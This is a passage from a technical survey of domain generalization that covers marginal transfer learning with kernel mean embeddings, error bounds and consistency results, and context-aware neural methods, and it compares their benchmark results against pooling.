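$$\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{k+1}}.$$

That is 25% for $k=0$, 10% for $k=8$ and 3.2% for $k=99$. A hundred unlabelled patients remove most of the error.

Suppose instead that $Y=1$ when $X$ exceeds a threshold $t$ drawn from $N(0,1)$ independently of $m$. Given $x$ and $m$, the probability that $Y=1$ is $\Phi(x)$, which does not depend on $m$. The best threshold for the predictor is therefore zero whether or not it sees $m$, and the error is 19.6% either way. Hospitals would behave like this if their doctors applied stricter or looser criteria for reasons unrelated to their patients. The same argument works for any $\mu$ under which the posterior and marginal are independent, because $\eta$ is then the same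 for every $P_X$ and the best predictor is the one that pooling is meant to learn.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, build a method for this second situation. Their model gives each domain a random intercept that shifts its labels and is independent of its inputs, so unlabelled data from a new domain don't change the intercept's distribution. For binary labels and a symmetric link function such as the logistic, the intercept doesn't affect the predicted label.

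Features of the marginal other than its mean can be informative. Blanchard and colleagues generated domains as ellipses with a common centre and different rotations, and labelled each point by which side of the major axis it fell on. Every domain has the same mean, but the shape of the cloud reveals the axis. Pooling did no better than guessing for any $N$ or $n$ they tried, while a predictor with access to the marginal improved as $N$ and $n$ increased.

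### The best attainable average

Let $R_P^*$ be the Bayes risk of domain $P$, meaning the lowest domain risk that any function of $x$ can achieve there. Let $f^*$ be a predictor of the form $f(P_X,x)$ with the lowest average risk. Lemma 9 of Blanchard and colleagues relates the two:

$$R_\mu(f^*)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}[R_P^*],$$

with equality if the posterior is a function of the marginal, that is, if some fixed map $F$ satisfies $P_{Y|X}=F(P_X)$ for almost every domain that $\mu$ produces.

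For any fixed domain $P$, the marginal $P_X$ is also fixed, so $f^*(P_X,\cdot)$ is a function of $x$ alone, and its risk on $P$ is at least $R_P^*$. Averaging over $P$ gives the inequality.

To show that the lower bound is attained, note that any marginal $P_X$ and the posterior $F(P_X)$ together define a complete domain. Let $g$ be the best predictor for that domain, and define $f(P_X,x)=g(x)$. For almost every $P$ from $\mu$, the domain constructed this way is $P$ itself, so $f$ has risk $R_P^*$ on it. The average risk of $f$ therefore equals the lower bound, and so does that of $f^*$. Since the risk of $f^*$ on a domain is never below the Bayes risk, the two must be equal on almost every domain.

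In the first threshold example, $F$ is the rule "compare $x$ with the mean of $P_X$", and both sides of the inequality are zero. In the second, the left side is 19.6% and the right side is still zero, because knowing $t$ is enough to classify without error. Gating nearly satisfies the condition, but two experts who gate the same plot differently would violate it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, two domains can have the same marginal while a patient's probability of being ill is 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other, and under zero-one loss the best prediction is "ill" in both.

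Even though $f^*$ attains the optimal average risk $R_\mu(f^*)$, it can do very badly on a particular domain. Suppose 90% of the hospitals with a certain marginal follow one labelling rule and the other 10% follow the opposite rule. For all these hospitals $f^*$ uses the majority rule, so it is always right at 90% of them and always wrong at the rest. Blanchard and colleagues leave open which further conditions on $\mu$ would keep $R_\mu(f^*)$ close to the average Bayes risk.

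### When context helps

For log loss, Slavutsky and Blei give an exact expression for the minimum extra loss of a predictor that reads only $x$, compared with one that also knows the domain $E$. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the domain's posterior for the label and the pooled one, which equals $I(Y;E\mid X)$, the information that the domain carries about the label once $x$ is known. In the first threshold example, this extra loss is 0.5 nats, out of a possible 0.69.

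Unlabelled data can recover some of this loss. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) defines the context of an input $X$ as a set $S$ of $k$ further inputs from the same domain, and proves that two conditions are necessary for $I(Y;S\mid X)$ to be positive.

The domain must provide information about the label beyond what $x$ provides, so $I(Y;E\mid X)>0$. Covariate shift rules this out by definition. The context must also provide information about the domain that $x$ does not, so $I(E;S\mid X)>0$. The second condition fails if, for example, the edge of every scan shows the scanner's brand, because an ordinary predictor could then infer the brand from a single image and adjust for it.

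The proof uses the fact that the context affects the label only through the domain. Once we know $x$ and $E$, further inputs have no bearing on $Y$, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(Y;S\mid X)\le\min\{\,I(Y;E\mid X),\ I(E;S\mid X)\,\}.$$

If either quantity on the right is zero, context is useless. If the context identifies the domain exactly, then $E$ is a function of $S$, so the first inequality becomes an equality and context recovers the whole loss.

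The two conditions together are not sufficient. For example, let two domains have inputs uniform on $[0,2]$ and a third have inputs uniform on $[1,3]$. The first two label inputs below 1 in opposite ways, and all three agree above 1. Both conditions hold, since context can distinguish the third domain from the others and knowing the domain helps with inputs below 1. But context cannot improve predictions for those inputs, because the first two domains have identical input marginals.

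### Testing for a benefit

Müller and colleagues test the conditions by training five models. Three predict the label, one from $x$ alone, one from $x$ and the context, and one from $x$ and the true domain. The other two predict the domain, with and without context. The table shows how well a single input and a context set identify the domain, and whether context improved label prediction.

| Data | Context size | Domain accuracy, one input | Domain accuracy, with context | Better labels? |
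|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five overlapping Gaussian clusters | 32 | 85.5–90.8% | 100% | Yes |
| Synthetic images of shapes | 128 | 43.8–50.0% | 98.0–99.6% | Yes |
| PACS, art held out | 4 | 99.7% | 100% | No |
| OfficeHome, product photos held out | 4 | 86.2% | 98.5% | No |

The Gaussian clusters are an instance of Simpson's paradox because $y$ rises with $x$ inside each domain but falls with $x$ in the pooled data. With context, a linear model recovered the rising trend within domains, including one left out of training. More flexible models sometimes failed to extrapolate to a cluster at the end of the row.

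On PACS, one picture is enough to tell a cartoon from a photograph, so context adds almost nothing. On OfficeHome, context helps identify the domain, but even the true domain label did not improve object classification. This may partly explain why methods that use unlabelled data have often failed to beat pooling on these two standard benchmarks.

Müller and colleagues point out that a poorly fitting model can make these tests misleading in either direction. For instance, domain information can appear to improve a linear model even when the true posterior is a single curve shared by all domains.

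A small set of training domains also makes context look more useful than it is. If the $N$ training domains all have different marginals, the marginal trivially determines the posterior across those domains. In the second threshold example, a predictor could memorize each training hospital's $m$ and $t$, recognize the hospital from its unlabelled patients, and make no errors on new patients there. If it then matched each new hospital to the training hospital with the closest mean and used that hospital's threshold, it would err 26.8% of the time, while a predictor that ignored the context would err 19.6% of the time. This is another reason to hold out whole domains, as in the Gaussian experiment.

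### Recognizing an unfamiliar domain

The summary of the context can also show that a new domain looks unlike the training domains. Müller and colleagues measure the distance from the new summary to its nearest neighbours among the training summaries, and flag the domain if that distance exceeds the 95th percentile of distances on validation data.

They tried this on ColoredMNIST, where the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. A digit's shape predicts the noisy label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. An ordinary model relies on colour. The researchers also trained a model to ignore colour, using data in which colour and label were unrelated, and used the detector to choose between the two models.

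| Model | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape only | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Chosen by detector, context of 1,024 images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Chosen by detector, single image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

The detector works without labels because the reversal changes how often an image's colour matches the class suggested by its shape. They match in 70% and 65% of images in the training domains, but in only 30% in the new one. A thousand images are enough to show this difference clearly, but a single image is not. Still, 73% is far below the best possible accuracy in the new domain, where predicting the opposite of the class that colour indicated in training would be right 90% of the time.

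In a second experiment, the models predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather after training on every season except winter. Context made little difference to accuracy in winter, when the mean squared error was 5.7 with context and 6.1 without, compared with about 2 in the training seasons. But the detector separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, whereas a detector based on single records did only slightly better than chance. The context-based detector can only detect changes in the inputs, so it would miss a hospital with familiar patients but new diagnostic criteria.

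### Neural networks that read a batch

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) uses the augmented input with deep networks. Each training step draws $K$ labelled examples from a single domain. The network adapts to the $K$ inputs without seeing their labels, then predicts the labels. Gradient descent on the prediction loss improves the adaptation and the prediction together. In the version closest to $f(P_X,x)$, a context network turns each input into a vector, and the predictor receives the average vector along with $x$. Another version uses these $K$ inputs to recompute the batch normalization statistics, which are the means and variances the network uses to rescale its internal signals.

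Handwriting shows why unlabelled data from the new domain could help. One writer's "2" can look exactly like another writer's "a". In one example, the adapted network classified an ambiguous character as "2" when it had only two unlabelled characters from the writer, but correctly classified it as "a" when it had 50.

The table gives average test accuracy. The "mixed batches" column is a control in which the context network trained on batches drawn from all domains at once.

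| Data (domains) | Pooling | Context network, mixed batches | Context network | Pooling, new statistics at test time | Trained with batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (writers) | 80.1% | 81.5% | 85.7% | 81.1% | 85.7% |
| Rotated MNIST (angles) | 93.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C (image corruptions) | 69.8% | 68.2% | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C (image corruptions) | 41.4% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 42.8% | 44.9% |

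FEMNIST matches the theory best, because its 35 test writers were not used in training and plausibly come from the same population as the others. Most of the gain on FEMNIST depended on training with one writer at a time. On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the statistics of an ordinary network provided 9.6 of the 11.1 points gained by the best method. The rotation experiment does not test new domains, since the test angles also appear in training. Zhang and colleagues chose these data sets because adaptation seemed likely to help, so the results can't be used to estimate how often it would help elsewhere.

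An average over the batch can dilute a detail that only one or two inputs contain. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) therefore use a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can attend to each earlier input separately. Their method, in-context risk minimization, trains the transformer on sequences whose inputs all come from one domain. They prove that if the context eventually reveals everything relevant about the domain, the loss falls to that of a predictor that knows the domain, which is lower than the loss from pooling whenever $I(Y;E\mid X)>0$.

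They also prove a result for new domains in which each class has Gaussian features. Unlabelled data can reveal the two clusters but not which of them is "diseased". An in-context learner can identify the diseased cluster by comparing the new domain with the training domains. Its predictions are optimal if the new domain is closer to some training domain than to any copy of a training domain with the labels swapped, even if it is far from all the training domains. The theorem guarantees that such a learner exists, but not that training will produce it.

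Their experiments include a control that trains on contexts mixed from all domains.

| Data | Pooling | In-context, no context | In-context, 100 inputs | Mixed training, no context | Mixed training, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, one test hospital) | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 90.7% |
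| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 38.4% | 39.3% |

Context again helps on FEMNIST. The 23-point gain on Camelyon17 has another cause, because it appears even with no context at test time and is just as large after mixed training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on sequences produces better image features. The architecture alone does not explain the gain, since the same transformer trained without context scored 50.1%.

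Unlabelled data did help on Camelyon17 in another way. TENT adjusts an ordinary network at test time to make its predictions more confident. With 100 images from the new hospital, TENT's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 89.4%. But its accuracy fell from 31.7% to 2.1% on Tiny ImageNet-C, so adapting a network that was not trained to adapt can be risky.

More recent methods summarize the domain in different ways. Yan and Guo (2025), in *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, adapt a pretrained model using the average features of a small batch and report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) describes a method that clusters image features into "pseudo-domains", which could help when a data release omits the hospital codes. As Camelyon17 illustrates, accuracy alone does not show whether context caused an improvement, so a control with mixed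 batches is worth running for these methods too.

### Adapting only the choice of inputs

With few training domains, it may be better to learn a simpler form of adaptation. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use the unlabelled data only to decide which input variables to predict from. In their main example, the outcome is $Y=C_1+C_2+\varepsilon_Y$, and the learner observes $C_2$ but only a proxy for $C_1$, $X=C_1-C_2+\varepsilon_X$. The variables $C_1$, $C_2$, $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_X$ are independent standard normals. Predicting from $C_2$ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and adding the proxy lowers it to 1.5.

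If a new domain adds noise of variance $v$ to the proxy, the error of the second predictor rises to $1.5+v/4$, so using the proxy does harm once $v$ exceeds 2. At that point, unlabelled data would show that the proxy's variance has risen from 3 to 5. Zuo and Wang's method uses the training domains to learn when such changes mean that a variable should be dropped, but it fits the predictors themselves to the pooled data. In simulations, the method did better than letting every coefficient vary with the domain when many variables needed no adaptation or when the training domains did not cover the shifts seen at test time. It also improved on fixed choices of variables in two applications, though the gains on census income data were small.

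Zuo and Wang also show that sometimes no summary of the unlabelled data can distinguish domains that need different predictors. In the example, noise of variance 4 produces the same distribution of $C_2$ and $X$ whether it affects the proxy or the hidden cause $C_1$. The predictor that uses the proxy has an error of 2.5 in both cases. Without the proxy, the error is 2 if the noise affected the proxy and 6 if it affected $C_1$. If both kinds of domain are equally common, keeping the proxy gives a lower average error, even though dropping it would be better in half of the domains.

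## The kernel method for marginal transfer learning and its error bounds

Learning a predictor $f(P_X,x)$ requires a class of functions that take a probability distribution as an input. Blanchard and colleagues build this class from kernels, which let an algorithm handle complicated inputs as long as it can measure the similarity between any two. They can then train the predictor with an ordinary support vector machine and bound its average risk on new domains.

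### Representing a distribution as a point

A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a similarity score that behaves like an inner product. For example, the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2)$ is 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $s$. Every kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions made up of weighted sums of the functions $k(x_i,\cdot)$ and their limits. The norm $\|f\|$ in this space limits how quickly $f$ can change between similar inputs, so penalizing it favours smooth predictors.

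The kernel mean embedding of a distribution is the average of these functions over its inputs:

$$\Psi(P_X)=\mathbb E_{X\sim P_X}[k'(X,\cdot)].$$

This embedding is a single point in the function space of the kernel $k'$, and the choice of $k'$ determines what information about the distribution it retains. With $k'(x,y)=xy$, the embedding retains only the mean. With $k'(x,y)=(1+xy)^2$, it also retains the variance. With a Gaussian kernel on a bounded set of inputs, no two distributions have the same embedding.

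We never have to write the embedding down, because the algorithm needs only inner products between embeddings. For samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $x'_1,\dots,x'_{n'}$ from two hospitals, the inner product is the average similarity between a patient from one and a patient from the other:

$$\langle\Psi(\hat P_X),\Psi(\hat P'_X)\rangle=\frac1{nn'}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n'}k'(x_i,x'_j).$$

Later methods summarize the marginal in other ways, for example with convolutional networks or image patches, as Müller and colleagues note.

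### The kernel for marginal transfer

The full kernel compares two pairs, each consisting of a marginal and an input, by multiplying two similarities:

$$k\big((P,x),(P',x')\big)=k_P(P,P')\,k_X(x,x').$$

The simplest choice for $k_P(P,P')$ would be the inner product $\langle\Psi(P),\Psi(P')\rangle$. But $\Psi$ is an average, so the embedding of a half-and-half mixture of $P$ and $Q$ is the midpoint of their embeddings. Every predictor in the resulting class would then satisfy

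$$f\big(\tfrac12P+\tfrac12Q,\,x\big)=\tfrac12f(P,x)+\tfrac12f(Q,x).$$

This is too restrictive. Suppose the right prediction depends on how widely a hospital's readings are spread. One hospital's readings are all 0, another's are all 1, and a third has equal numbers of both. Only the third has any spread, but the formula forces its prediction to be the average of the other two.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore apply a second, nonlinear kernel to the embeddings, such as

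$$k_P(P,P')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Psi(P)-\Psi(P')\|^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Expanding the exponential produces products of averages, such as the squared mean, which are needed to express the variance. In the earlier example, where each domain's inputs are drawn from $N(m,1)$, a Gaussian $k'$ of width 1 and $s=0.5$ give $k_P=0.70$ for domains whose means differ by 1 and $k_P=0.17$ for domains whose means differ by 3.

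### The objective and two special cases

The algorithm chooses the function that minimizes the average training loss plus a penalty:

$$\hat f_\lambda=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f(\hat P_i,x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big)+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

Here $\hat P_i$ is the sample of inputs from domain $i$ and $n_i$ is its size. The minimum is over the function space of $k$, which usually has infinitely many dimensions, but the solution always has the form

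$$\hat f_\lambda(P,x)=\sum_{i=1}^N k_P(\hat P_i,P)\,g_i(x),\qquad g_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\alpha_{ij}\,k_X(x_{ij},x).$$

The method learns one function $g_i$ for each training hospital. For a new hospital, it takes a weighted sum of these functions, with more weight on those from hospitals whose patients look similar to the new hospital's.

If $k_P=1$ for every pair of domains, the weights no longer depend on the new hospital. The sum is then a single function of $x$, and the algorithm is equivalent to pooling with the kernel $k_X$.

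If $k_P$ is 1 for a domain compared with itself and 0 for any two distinct domains, the penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_i\|g_i\|^2$. The objective splits into $N$ separate problems, so each training hospital gets its own classifier. For a new hospital, all the weights are zero, so the prediction for every patient is zero. Blanchard and colleagues also tried values between 0 and 1 for all distinct pairs, which gives a standard method for multi-task learning. This method always did worse than pooling on new domains.

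The Gaussian $k_P$ covers the range between these extremes. It is almost constant when $s$ is very large and almost zero between distinct domains when $s$ is very small. So if the marginals contain no useful information, the method can still approximate pooling, provided validation selects a large $s$.

### A bound that depends only on the number of domains

The main bounds require only the looser of the two sampling models described earlier, which Blanchard and colleagues call "agnostic". It assumes that whole data sets are drawn independently, but nothing about their sizes or how the examples in them are generated.

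Under the agnostic model, the natural risk $\tilde R(f)$ is the expected average loss on a new data set when $f$ reads the inputs in that data set, not the exact marginal. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $B$. Theorem 5 of Blanchard and colleagues implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$\tilde R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\,\mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell\big(g(\hat P_i,X_i),Y_i\big)\right|\right]+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

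In the middle term, the $\sigma_i$ are random signs and $(X_i,Y_i)$ is one random example from data set $i$. The proof combines two steps from the earlier analysis of predictors that take only $x$ as input. It treats each data set as one observation, then replaces the average loss on that data set with the loss on one random example from it.

Theorem 11 applies this to kernels. For functions with $\|f\|\le R$ and a kernel with $k(z,z)\le1$, the Rademacher complexity on $N$ points is

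$$\frac RN\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i k(z_i,\cdot)\Big\|\ \le\ \frac RN\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^N k(z_i,z_i)}\ \le\ \frac{R}{\sqrt N}.$$

The number of dimensions does not appear, so it makes no difference that the inputs now include whole distributions. Let $b_0$ be the largest possible loss when the prediction is 0, and let $L$ be the most the loss can change per unit change in the prediction. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ with $\|f\|\le R$ satisfies

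$$\tilde R(f)\le\hat R(f)+(b_0+LR)\,\frac{2+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}.$$

The hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf)$ of a support vector machine has $b_0=L=1$. With $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the loss is at most 2, and the margin is 2.36 for 10 domains, 0.75 for 100 and 0.24 for 1,000. For any $R$, the margin exceeds the largest possible loss when there are fewer than 14 domains, and reducing the margin to a tenth of that loss takes about 1,400 domains.

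The margin does not depend on $n$, the number of patients in each data set. Extra patients can still help, because $\tilde R$ itself depends on $n$. In the earlier example with a moving threshold, the lowest possible error is 10% for a predictor given data sets of 9 inputs and 3.2% for one given data sets of 100. Theorem 11 bounds the difference between training and average risk in both cases, but it does not show how good the best predictor is.

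### The cost of estimating the marginal

To study the effect of larger data sets, Blanchard and colleagues use the two-stage model and the risk $R_\mu(f)$, in which $f$ takes the exact marginal as input. Training uses only estimated marginals, and this difference adds a second term to the error bound.

The estimated embedding $\Psi(\hat P_X)$ is an average of $n$ independent functions with mean $\Psi(P_X)$, so its typical error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. With a Gaussian $k_P$ of width $s$, an error of size $d$ in the embedding changes the prediction by at most $Rd/s$, and the loss by at most $LRd/s$. The result, which follows from Theorem 15 and is stated in Corollary 16, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ with $\|f\|\le R$ satisfies

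$$R_\mu(f)\le\hat R(f)+(b_0+LR)\,\frac{2+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}+\frac{2LR}{s\sqrt n}.$$

If domain sizes vary, the expected value of $1/\sqrt{n_i}$ replaces $1/\sqrt n$, so a few very small data sets can noticeably increase the bound. A less smooth $k_P$ gives a slower rate, $n^{-\alpha/2}$ with $\alpha<1$.

With $N=100$, $R=s=1$ and the hinge loss, the first term is 0.75. The second adds 0.02 for 10,000 patients per hospital and 0.2 for 100. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggest that when $n$ is much larger than $N$, keeping a random subset of about $N$ examples per domain loses little accuracy. This saves computing time, which grows between quadratically and cubically with $Nn$ for a standard solver. But the advice depends on $s$. With $s=0.1$, the second term is 2 for 100 patients, because the predictor is then sensitive to differences between marginals that are too small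 to estimate reliably from so few patients.

The bound in the 2011 paper had an extra factor of $\log N$ in the term for $n$, so data sets had to grow as domains were added. The newer proof avoids this by averaging the estimation error over domains instead of controlling all $N$ errors at once.

### What universal consistency promises

A method is universally consistent if its risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the data grow, whatever the distribution. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for $\hat f_\lambda$ under the agnostic model. Their proof requires the inputs to lie in a compact set, such as a closed and bounded region, and the loss to satisfy the conditions of Theorem 11. The kernels must be bounded and universal, where universal means that functions in their spaces can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Gaussian kernels are universal. The penalty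 $\lambda$ must shrink to zero slowly enough that $\lambda N/\ln N\to\infty$.

The proof shows why the penalty needs both conditions. Predicting 0 everywhere costs at most $b_0$, so the minimizer must satisfy $\lambda\|\hat f_\lambda\|^2\le b_0$ and its norm is at most $\sqrt{b_0/\lambda}$. We can use this as $R$ in Theorem 11, and the margin then goes to zero if $\lambda$ shrinks slowly enough. Now take any small $\varepsilon$. Because the kernel is universal, its space contains some $f_0$ whose risk is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible. Comparing the two functions gives

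$$\tilde R(\hat f_\lambda)\le\inf_f\tilde R(f)+\frac\varepsilon2+\lambda\|f_0\|^2+2\times\text{margin},$$

and the last two terms vanish as $N$ grows.

This result requires only $N$ to grow. With data sets of nine inputs, the risk in the threshold example tends to the best risk achievable from nine inputs. Consistency for the risk with exact marginals also requires $n$ to go to infinity, but $n$ can grow at any rate relative to $N$ if $\lambda$ shrinks slowly enough. In either case, consistency does not guarantee the best possible error at each hospital, since the marginal may not determine the posterior.

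Consistency gives no rate because nothing limits the norm of $f_0$. If the relationship between marginals and labels is complicated, $f_0$ might need a very large norm, and $\lambda\|f_0\|^2$ would then stay large until $N$ was also very large. Ordinary supervised learning has the same limitation, since no method can guarantee a single rate for all distributions. The margin, which is the part of the bound that we can calculate, also shrinks slowly. With $\lambda=1/\sqrt N$, the hinge loss and $\delta=0.05$, it is 1.55 for 100 domains, 0.41 for 10,000 and 0.12 for a million.

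A rate does follow if we assume the best predictor has norm at most some known $R$. Minimizing the training loss over functions with norm at most $R$ then gives a risk that exceeds the best by at most twice the two-stage margin, which is of order $1/\sqrt N+1/\sqrt n$. However, the best predictor for the hinge loss jumps between $-1$ and $+1$ at the class boundary, while functions in a Gaussian kernel's space are continuous, so the assumption fails unless there is a gap between the classes.

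### Experiments against pooling

Blanchard and colleagues compared their method with pooling on the rotated ellipses described earlier and on three other problems, always testing on new domains.

- The Parkinson's data contain about 200 voice recordings from each of 42 patients. The task is to predict a clinician's symptom score, with seven patients held out.
- In the satellite data, each domain is a simulated launch of two small satellites. The task is to tell which satellite produced each radio measurement, with ten of 50 launches held out.
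- The cytometry data come from 30 healthy donors, with ten held out, and the task is to separate two types of cell.

The table shows percentage error, except for Parkinson's disease, where it shows the root mean squared error of the symptom score.

| Data | Training domains | Examples per domain | Marginal transfer | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses | 16 | 8 | 36.0 | 49.1 |
| Ellipses | 16 | 256 | 23.8 | 50.0 |
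| Ellipses | 256 | 16 | 31.0 | 49.7 |
| Ellipses | 256 | 256 | 1.3 | 49.9 |
| Parkinson's | 10 | 20 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| Parkinson's | 35 | 100 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Satellites | 10 | 5 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Satellites | 40 | 5 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Satellites | 40 | all | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Cytometry | 5 | 1,024 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Cytometry | 20 | 1,024 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Cytometry | 20 | 16,384 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

More domains are not always better than more examples per domain. In the ellipse experiment, with 4,096 training examples in total, 16 domains of 256 examples gave a lower error than 256 domains of 16. Sixteen points are too few to show clearly which way an ellipse is tilted, so the training marginals were very noisy. The test domains had a million points each, so this experiment tests $R_\mu$, whose bound has a separate term for $n$.

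In the Parkinson's data, with more than 15 training patients, pooling hardly improved and its error stayed near 12, while marginal transfer kept improving. But marginal transfer did worse than pooling in eight of the 60 combinations of $N$ and $n$, all with at most 20 training patients and fewer than 50 recordings per patient.

The satellite results are weaker than Blanchard and colleagues suggest. They describe marginal transfer's error as much lower than pooling's, but it was higher in 10 of 20 settings, including all four with five examples per launch. The clear gains, of 1 to 1.5 points, came from using all the data from 30 or 40 launches.

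For cytometry, marginal transfer was better in every setting, but always by less than one percentage point. Using 16 times as many cells per donor made almost no difference, as the bound would suggest when $n$ is far larger than $N$. In this experiment $k'$ was linear, so the embedding contained only the average of each cell measurement, and the predictor could not respond to the shape of a donor's clusters. The consistency theorem does not apply, since a linear kernel is not universal. None of the bounds covers the approximations that Blanchard and colleagues used to speed up training in these experiments.

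Zhu and colleagues help explain the small gains by comparing the best predictor that uses only $x$ with the best one that also uses some information about the domain, such as its marginal. The difference between their error rates is at most the probability that the two predictors disagree. It is at least the second predictor's average confidence over all inputs, counting confidence as zero where the two agree. Confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. In the moving-threshold example, the predictors disagree on 25% of inputs and the second is always certain, so both bounds are 25 percentage points. If one boundary already separates most cells correctly in every donor, the predictors rarely disagree except about doubtful cells, so the gain must be small however well the method learns.

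### More than two classes

The bounds above are for a single real-valued prediction. Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization*, extended the method to $c$ classes by learning one score $f_m(P_X,x)$ for each class. They split the error into three parts, due to estimating the marginals, sampling examples and sampling domains. After combining the last two, the bound has a term of order

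$$\frac{\log^{3/2}(cN)}{\sqrt N}$$

and another of order $\sqrt{\log(N)/n}$ when $k_P$ is Gaussian. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 therefore increases the bound only modestly. Older bounds for ordinary multi-class learning grew in proportion to $c$ or its square root.

The logarithmic dependence on $c$ requires a loss that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in any score. Multinomial logistic loss meets this condition, as does the Crammer–Singer loss, which penalizes only the strongest competitor to the correct class. Two other common losses sum penalties over all the classes, which puts a factor of $c$ back into the bound. The logarithmic dependence also requires a suitable limit on the combined size of the scores, which the usual sum-of-squares penalty provides.

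The result is informative about how the error depends on $c$, but its constants are too large for practical uses such as estimating how many domains a hospital network would need. With 10 classes, 1,000 domains and normalized kernels, the domain term exceeds 25 even for functions with norm 1.

Deshmukh and colleagues also compared their method with pooling.

| Data | Training domains | Test domains | Classes | Error, pooling | Error, marginal transfer |
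|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated stripes | 80 | 20 | 10 | 70.7% | 25.4% |
| Satellites | 400 | 100 | 3 | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Phone sensors, human activity | 20 | 10 | 6 | 1.69% | 1.68% |
| Rotated digits | 80 | 20 | 10 | 22.8% | 21.4% |

In the activity data, each domain is a volunteer carrying a phone while walking, sitting or lying down. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that the volunteers are so alike that pooling is already the best approach. The error was also only 1.7%, which left little room for improvement. The improvement on the satellite data was larger than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because there were ten times as many training launches, but the task also changed from two satellites to three.

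### Assumptions that give a rate

Blanchard and colleagues left faster rates under extra assumptions to future work. In *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023) wrote that the kernel method's convergence rate was unknown and proposed a different algorithm whose rate they could derive.

They use squared loss, for which the best predictor on domain $P$ is its regression function $f_P(x)$, the mean label given $x$. Their central assumption is that a fixed linear operator $G$ turns embeddings into regression functions:

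$$f_P=G\,\Psi(P_X)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random function with mean zero, independent of the marginal. Learning $G$ resembles ordinary linear regression, except that both the explanatory variable and the response are functions.

The algorithm first fits a separate regression to each training domain, and may use a different kernel for each. It then regresses the $N$ fitted functions on the $N$ estimated embeddings, with a penalty, to obtain $\hat G$. For a new hospital, it computes the embedding from unlabelled patient data and applies $\hat G$, which produces a predictor without further training.

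The theorem bounds the excess over the lowest possible average risk. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$C\,\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{\delta^2}\,N^{-1/(1+c_6)}.$$

The constant $c_6$, between 0 and 1, reflects the effective number of directions in which the embeddings vary. The rate is $N^{-1/2}$ when $c_6=1$ and approaches $1/N$ as $c_6$ falls towards 0. The number of examples $n$ affects only $C$, which decreases as $n$ grows but does not go to zero. The bound grows quickly as $\delta$ shrinks, because the proof relies partly on Chebyshev's inequality, which is much weaker than McDiarmid's for rare events. For 95% confidence, the factor before the rate is about $1{,}750\,C$.

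This rate requires strong assumptions. The model is linear in the embedding, so a domain that mixes two others must have the average of their regression functions, apart from noise. Blanchard and colleagues introduced a second kernel to avoid this restriction. Holzleitner and colleagues describe their linear model as a first step towards nonlinear operators.

They also assume that the errors in the fitted functions and embeddings average to zero and are independent of the estimated embeddings. Penalized regression generally violates the first part because it shrinks estimates towards zero. The second part is doubtful because an estimated embedding is the true one plus a sampling error, so the estimate and the error are normally correlated. In ordinary regression, noise in the explanatory variable flattens the estimated slope, and adding data points does not correct this. Similarly, adding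 domains with the same small $n$ would not correct it here. The bound still goes to zero as $N$ grows with $n$ fixed, but that result depends on assuming that this problem does not occur.

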